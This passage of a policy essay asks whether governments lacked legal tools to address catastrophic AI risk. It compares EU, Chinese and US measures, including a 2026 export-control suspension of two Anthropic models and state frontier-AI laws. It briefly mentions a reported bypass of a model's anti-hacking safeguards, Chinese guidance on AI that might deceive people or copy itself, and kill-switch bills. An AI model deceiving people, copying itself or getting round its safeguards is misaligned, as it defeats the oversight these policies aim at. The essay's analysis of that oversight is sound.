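| A training compute threshold and a central AI Office to enforce the rules | November 2023 | After |
| Adversarial testing, and a list of dangers that includes weapons and loss of control | December 2023 | After |

France nearly stopped the later additions. It had written the first duties for general-purpose developers in May 2022, but by late 2023 it was arguing with Germany and Italy for voluntary self-regulation. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that none of the three supported the presidency's approach shortly before the final talks. Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". The French government plainly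 knew that the instrument existed, so its reversal is evidence about political will.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### China's three sets of rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can issue binding rules with other ministries under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. It moved faster than the EU because it didn't have to wait for a new statute. It issued three sets of rules in under two years, and the later sets relied on the earlier ones.

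The first, in force from 1 March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos people see or which jobs a delivery driver gets. Users gained the right to switch off personalized recommendations, and companies could no longer use people's habits to charge them unfairly different prices. The definition of recommendation algorithms also included algorithms that generate content.

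Two duties in these rules became the basis for what followed. They applied to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that could shape what people think or help them organise:

- Algorithm filing: within ten working days of launch, the company tells the regulator what type of algorithm it uses and for what, and submits its own assessment of the algorithm. The regulator published the first 30 filings in August 2022.
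- Security assessment: the company checks its safeguards and reports to the authorities. This procedure came from rules for online services that took effect on 30 November 2018, exactly four years before ChatGPT's release.

The second set covered "deep synthesis", the regulator's term for artificial text, images, sound and video. The definition expressly included text generation and question answering, so the rules covered chatbots. Chinese officials issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect in January 2023.

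China's interim measures on generative AI followed in July 2023. They refer companies to the recommendation rules for the filing procedure and to the deep synthesis rules for labels.

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | March 2022 | January 2023 | August 2023 |
| Algorithm filing | Introduced | Carried over | Carried over |
| Security assessment | Carried over from 2018 | Carried over | Carried over |
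| Labels on artificial content | Basic duty | Detailed rules | Carried over |
| Main additions | Choice for users, limits on unfair pricing | Identity checks, control of training data | Lawful sources of training data, standards for the people who label it |

Officials used these procedures to decide which chatbots companies could release to the public, and few governments had as much control over the release of AI models. Baidu, a search company, released Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect.

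They used this control mainly to manage information. The 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. But they don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model for its own use without filing anything under them.

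Chinese officials were at least aware of the larger worry. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. A February 2024 technical document on security assessments told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but its detailed tests covered other harms, such as banned content and discrimination. Heim and Koessler also mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI", which would need stricter safety measures.

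### Whether a tool for other harms counts

A defender of the lack-of-levers explanation can reply that the EU and China were no better equipped in 2022 than anyone else to deal with catastrophic risk, because neither had a policy instrument for it. Checking a recruitment program for bias does not show whether AI could help someone make a pathogen, and testing whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party does not show whether it might escape human control.

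This fairly describes the texts as they stood, particularly the European one, which limited new high-risk uses to eight areas, but it explains less convincingly why they stayed that way. The AI Act was still a draft, and negotiators could add anything they agreed on. Once they wanted rules for the most capable models, they went from no draft text to a deal in 52 days. They kept the documentation and cybersecurity duties of 2022 and took the list of dangers from abroad. In China, officials could have asked about weapons in the self-assessment that companies already had to file.

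The task was harder than the 52 days suggest. Negotiators required evaluations that reflected the "state of the art" but left it to be defined in later codes of practice and standards. An earlier version could have done the same, but in early 2022 it would have had much less state of the art to refer to.

People who worried about advanced AI had also seen an opportunity in the European Act. A forum post, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, welcomed the Slovenian article because "for the first time ever regulating general AI is on the table", even though the article mostly exempted such systems. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which had pressed NIST on catastrophic risk, campaigned for the Act to cover general purpose systems. In its published arguments, it stressed dividing responsibility fairly between developers and the companies that used their models. So at least one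 advocacy group had a specific request for a government that was writing a law, which fits poorly with the recollection that there was almost nothing to ask for.

Officials also had a defensible reason to address existing harms first. In 2022, biased hiring software and faked videos were already doing harm, while no available model was likely to help much with a biological weapon. That choice was a judgement about which risks mattered, so it fits a lack of belief in catastrophic risks better than a lack of policy instruments.

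These two cases support only a modest conclusion. Having an instrument, or a nearly finished one, was not enough to bring catastrophic risk into policy, but it may have helped a great deal once lawmakers became concerned. The EU already had a bill under negotiation, so it could put duties on loss of control into a statute. The American reporting duty lasted only as long as the executive order that created it.

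### The four requirements in the EU and China

- Legal power: China had it and was using it. The EU could legislate to keep its single market uniform, but the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024 and its duties on general-purpose models began a year later.
- Written design: both had rules for systems like ChatGPT before its release. Neither text dealt with weapons or loss of control.
- Technical means: companies could file details of an algorithm or keep documents without any new science. The Council's text of November 2022 planned EU testing facilities for AI, but nobody had yet built the tests for dangerous abilities that the final law assumes.
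- Staff and money: the Chinese regulator was already processing filings in 2022. The Commission had no office for supervising AI models until it set up the AI Office in 2024.

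## Whether the reused tools were strong enough

Defenders of the lack-of-levers explanation could accept that the 2023 policies reused existing tools but object that those tools were weak. The powers the US government used that year let it ask AI developers for information and promises. Developers did not need a licence to train a model, and the government had no procedure for stopping a dangerous training run. If stronger tools needed new legislation, officials may have done little before 2023 because their existing powers could not achieve much.

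The twelve ideas Muehlhauser published in April 2023 are a test of this objection because they show what a well-informed advocate wanted shortly before the government acted.

### The twelve ideas in December 2026

In the table, "partly in 2023" means federal officials used existing powers or budgets that year to do some of what Muehlhauser wanted. The statutes in the second group are state laws.

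| Idea | Group | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Not done | No standing rule, though officials restricted two models for 18 days |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Not done | A bill on exported chips is close to passing |
| 3. Tracking of chips, licences for large clusters | Partly in 2023 | Cluster reports ended in January 2025; no licence |
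| 4. Tracking of frontier models, licences to develop them | Partly in 2023 | Model reports ended in January 2025; no federal licence |
| 5. Security rules for frontier models | Partly in 2023 | Company promises, and published plans in California |
| 6. Safety tests, some by an independent auditor | Later, by statute | Voluntary tests, and compulsory audits in Illinois |
| 7. Research on making models safe and testing them | Partly in 2023 | NIST works on tests with a small budget |
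| 8. Research on defensive information security | Partly in 2023 | The Pentagon's research agency began a contest in August 2023 for AI that repairs software |
| 9. Antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety | Not done | Apparently no new exemption |
| 10. Reports of AI incidents | Later, by statute | Compulsory in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| 11. Clearer liability for AI harms | Not done | Bills in Congress |
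| 12. Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Not done | Bills in Congress |

Officials completed none of the five ideas they started in 2023. For ideas 3 and 4, they collected reports but did not require licences. Existing powers were enough to gather information and fund research, but Muehlhauser also wanted the government to be able to refuse permission. He warned that without licences for large clusters, a developer could escape other rules by using undeclared computing power.

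But his list exaggerates the shortage. He deliberately left out export controls on advanced chips, noting that the United States already had them. The list was of things the government should start doing, so it included few that it already did. Some of the ideas not yet carried out could also use existing law. The Defense Production Act already gave companies a defence against some antitrust claims if they cooperated under a government-sponsored agreement for national defence.

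Congress was considering stronger measures by late 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Muehlhauser had suggested a simpler measure for large clusters, a power switch with no network connection, and believed most data centres lacked one.

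Chip security is the idea closest to becoming federal law. The Chip Security Act would require some means of checking whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden country. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a committee version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose between methods such as location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a buyer who expects an inspection can move the evidence first. On 3 December the Act cleared its last hurdle for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass that bill.

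It is unclear how far technical limits were ever the obstacle. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says staff at Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

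Even if the Act passes, it will carry out only part of Muehlhauser's idea. It concerns chip smuggling to China, whereas he also wanted chips that could limit their own use or be shut down remotely in an emergency.

### An old power that stopped two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an old power to do much more than send a questionnaire. Its letter to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless the company had a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Tech Policy Press, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking*).

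According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

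The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and an existing export regulation, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The act was about four years old when ChatGPT appeared. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

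The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks and work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models. They also report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

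For a few weeks, then, the government had something close to a licensing system for releasing frontier models. It created this system without a new statute, only ten days after President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing that disclaimed any compulsory licence.

The power still had large gaps. It applied only to foreigners' access, so a company that could limit a model to Americans might have complied and kept offering it. The letter did not stop anyone from training a model. Ghaffary and Eastland note doubts about whether export controls can cover access to a model at all, and the department withdrew the restrictions while that question was unresolved. But the episode is strong evidence against the claim that old powers could support only requests for information. Officials had the same statute in 2021, though no model at the time gave them a comparable reason to use it.

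### What outlasted the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with his policy. The order's reporting requirement ended with it, because the Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the new administration could have sent the same questions again.

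It is doubtful that any company ever reported a finished training run above 10²⁶ operations. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found no publicly known model above that threshold on 30 December 2024, three weeks before the revocation. About 20 had passed the European threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, exceeded 10²⁶. The duty covered plans as well as finished models, so companies may have told the department about such training in confidence, but there seems to be no public record of it.

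Developers could also keep a capable model below the threshold by having it use more computation when it answers questions. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not count this computation. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can usually reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶ and trigger no report. The order also left unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, counted towards the total.

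Other measures fared differently:

| Measure | What it rested on | After January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from developers | Executive order using an old statute | Ended with the order |
| Export licences for model weights | Regulation under an old statute | Withdrawn before enforcement |
| Chip controls of October 2022 | Regulation under an old statute | Kept, but loosened for some chips |
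| NIST's risk framework | Instruction from Congress | Kept, under revision |
| US AI Safety Institute | NIST's general powers | Kept, under a new name |
| Testing agreements with developers | Contract | Continued |

The legal basis explains only part of this pattern. The institute survived without a statute of its own, while the rule on model weights fell even though it rested on the same body of law as the chip controls. The administration mostly kept what served its own aims, especially national security and competition with China. It also changed course on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and that in November 2026 it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in other countries.

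Seven weeks before the revocation, Leicht (2024) had warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the order was in danger and that the institute might lose its power too. He thought advocates should have put more of their effort into building such institutions. In his view, a rule about future dangers burdens companies at once but makes nobody's life noticeably better for years, so opponents organise quickly. A testing body places little burden on companies and can build credibility before it has to recommend anything unpopular. He conceded that this advice is less persuasive if severe danger arrives without smaller accidents first.

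### What the states added

California almost enacted a strong law while the federal order was still in force. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which used 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million to determine which models it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether a law should be based on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks". The state had the legal power and a complete text, and lacked only the governor's agreement.

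Three states have since passed laws on frontier models, each with a duty that the American measures of 2023 lacked:

- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The 2023 order asked for plans and test results but contained no general duty to report accidents. SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations, but it counts fine-tuning, and it makes the largest developers publish how they will manage catastrophic risks.
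- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. In 2023 federal officials worked out for themselves which companies to question. The Act also sets a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, requires annual independent audits. Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, companies chose their own outside testers and nobody had to check the company's work.

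Companies can meet the California and New York duties mostly by disclosing what they know, as they could with the federal questionnaire. The Illinois duty depends more on technical means, because an auditor needs a standard to judge a developer against.

State legislatures gained no new powers between 2021 and 2025, so they could have passed these laws earlier if they had wanted to, although the drafters would have had less research to work from. A president who wants a licensing system can say that Congress hasn't provided the power, but Congress has no such excuse. State lawmakers also needed persuading. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports in 2026 and intends to bring it back.

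### Old agencies against the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump used existing agencies for nearly the opposite purpose. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) describes state AI laws as a patchwork that threatens American leadership, and directs federal officials to act against them:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
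- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in ways the Constitution forbids.
- States with laws on that list could lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones.
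- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

All these agencies and the broadband programme existed before ChatGPT. The method also resembled the 2023 order's, with deadlines for agencies and conditions on grants.

The president turned to existing powers after Congress refused to create a new one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The new order could not repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the trade commission has the authority to override one.

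The pressure may have worked anyway. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's lawmakers may have had other reasons to weaken the law. Illinois still adopted its audits seven months after the federal order.

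### Whether a fragile tool is a weak one

The short life of the 2023 reporting duty can support the explanation that governments lacked levers over AI developers. A company that expects the next president to cancel a rule can comply on paper and put off any costly change. Officials who also expect the cancellation may decide that the rule is not worth a fight with industry. On this view, a government has a real lever over AI developers only when a statute creates the duty and funds the staff to enforce it.

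But statutes also fail without political support. Legislators weakened Colorado's AI statute, postponed some of the duties in the EU's, and gave NIST far less money for AI than they had authorised. The advantage of a statute is that cancelling it is slower and more public.

Durability is also a drawback if the law turns out to be a mistake, because Congress would have to act again to correct it. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece, a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He opposes the new chip bills for the same reason. The article is advocacy, but its example supports Muehlhauser's worry that a strong policy may do harm.

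There is some evidence that governments choose AI policies to suit the tools they have. Early in 2026 a contributor to an online forum scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. The scale ran from 0, for a risk the document did not mention, to 3, for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, with alignment and control problems highest at 1.04 and economic risks lowest at 0.30. The contributor concluded that policy depends on what institutions can already do rather than on the size of the risk.

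The method is too weak to establish this. One person apparently gave all 609 scores, with no second rater, and inferred what institutions could do from the pattern of results instead of measuring it separately. The contributor also chose documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which would by itself raise the scores for alignment and control. The highest scores went to companies' own safety policies, so they are weak evidence of what governments were equipped to do. Even if the pattern is real, cause and effect may run the other way, since Britain had almost nobody who could test a frontier model until ministers decided to pay for testers.

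The argument that the reused tools were too weak is strongest for licences and for orders to stop training inside the United States, which a president in 2021 probably could not have imposed without Congress. It is much weaker for reporting requirements. The duty to report lasted less than fifteen months because President Biden created it late in his term. If he had signed the same order in early 2021, the government could have collected nearly four years of reports before a successor could cancel it.
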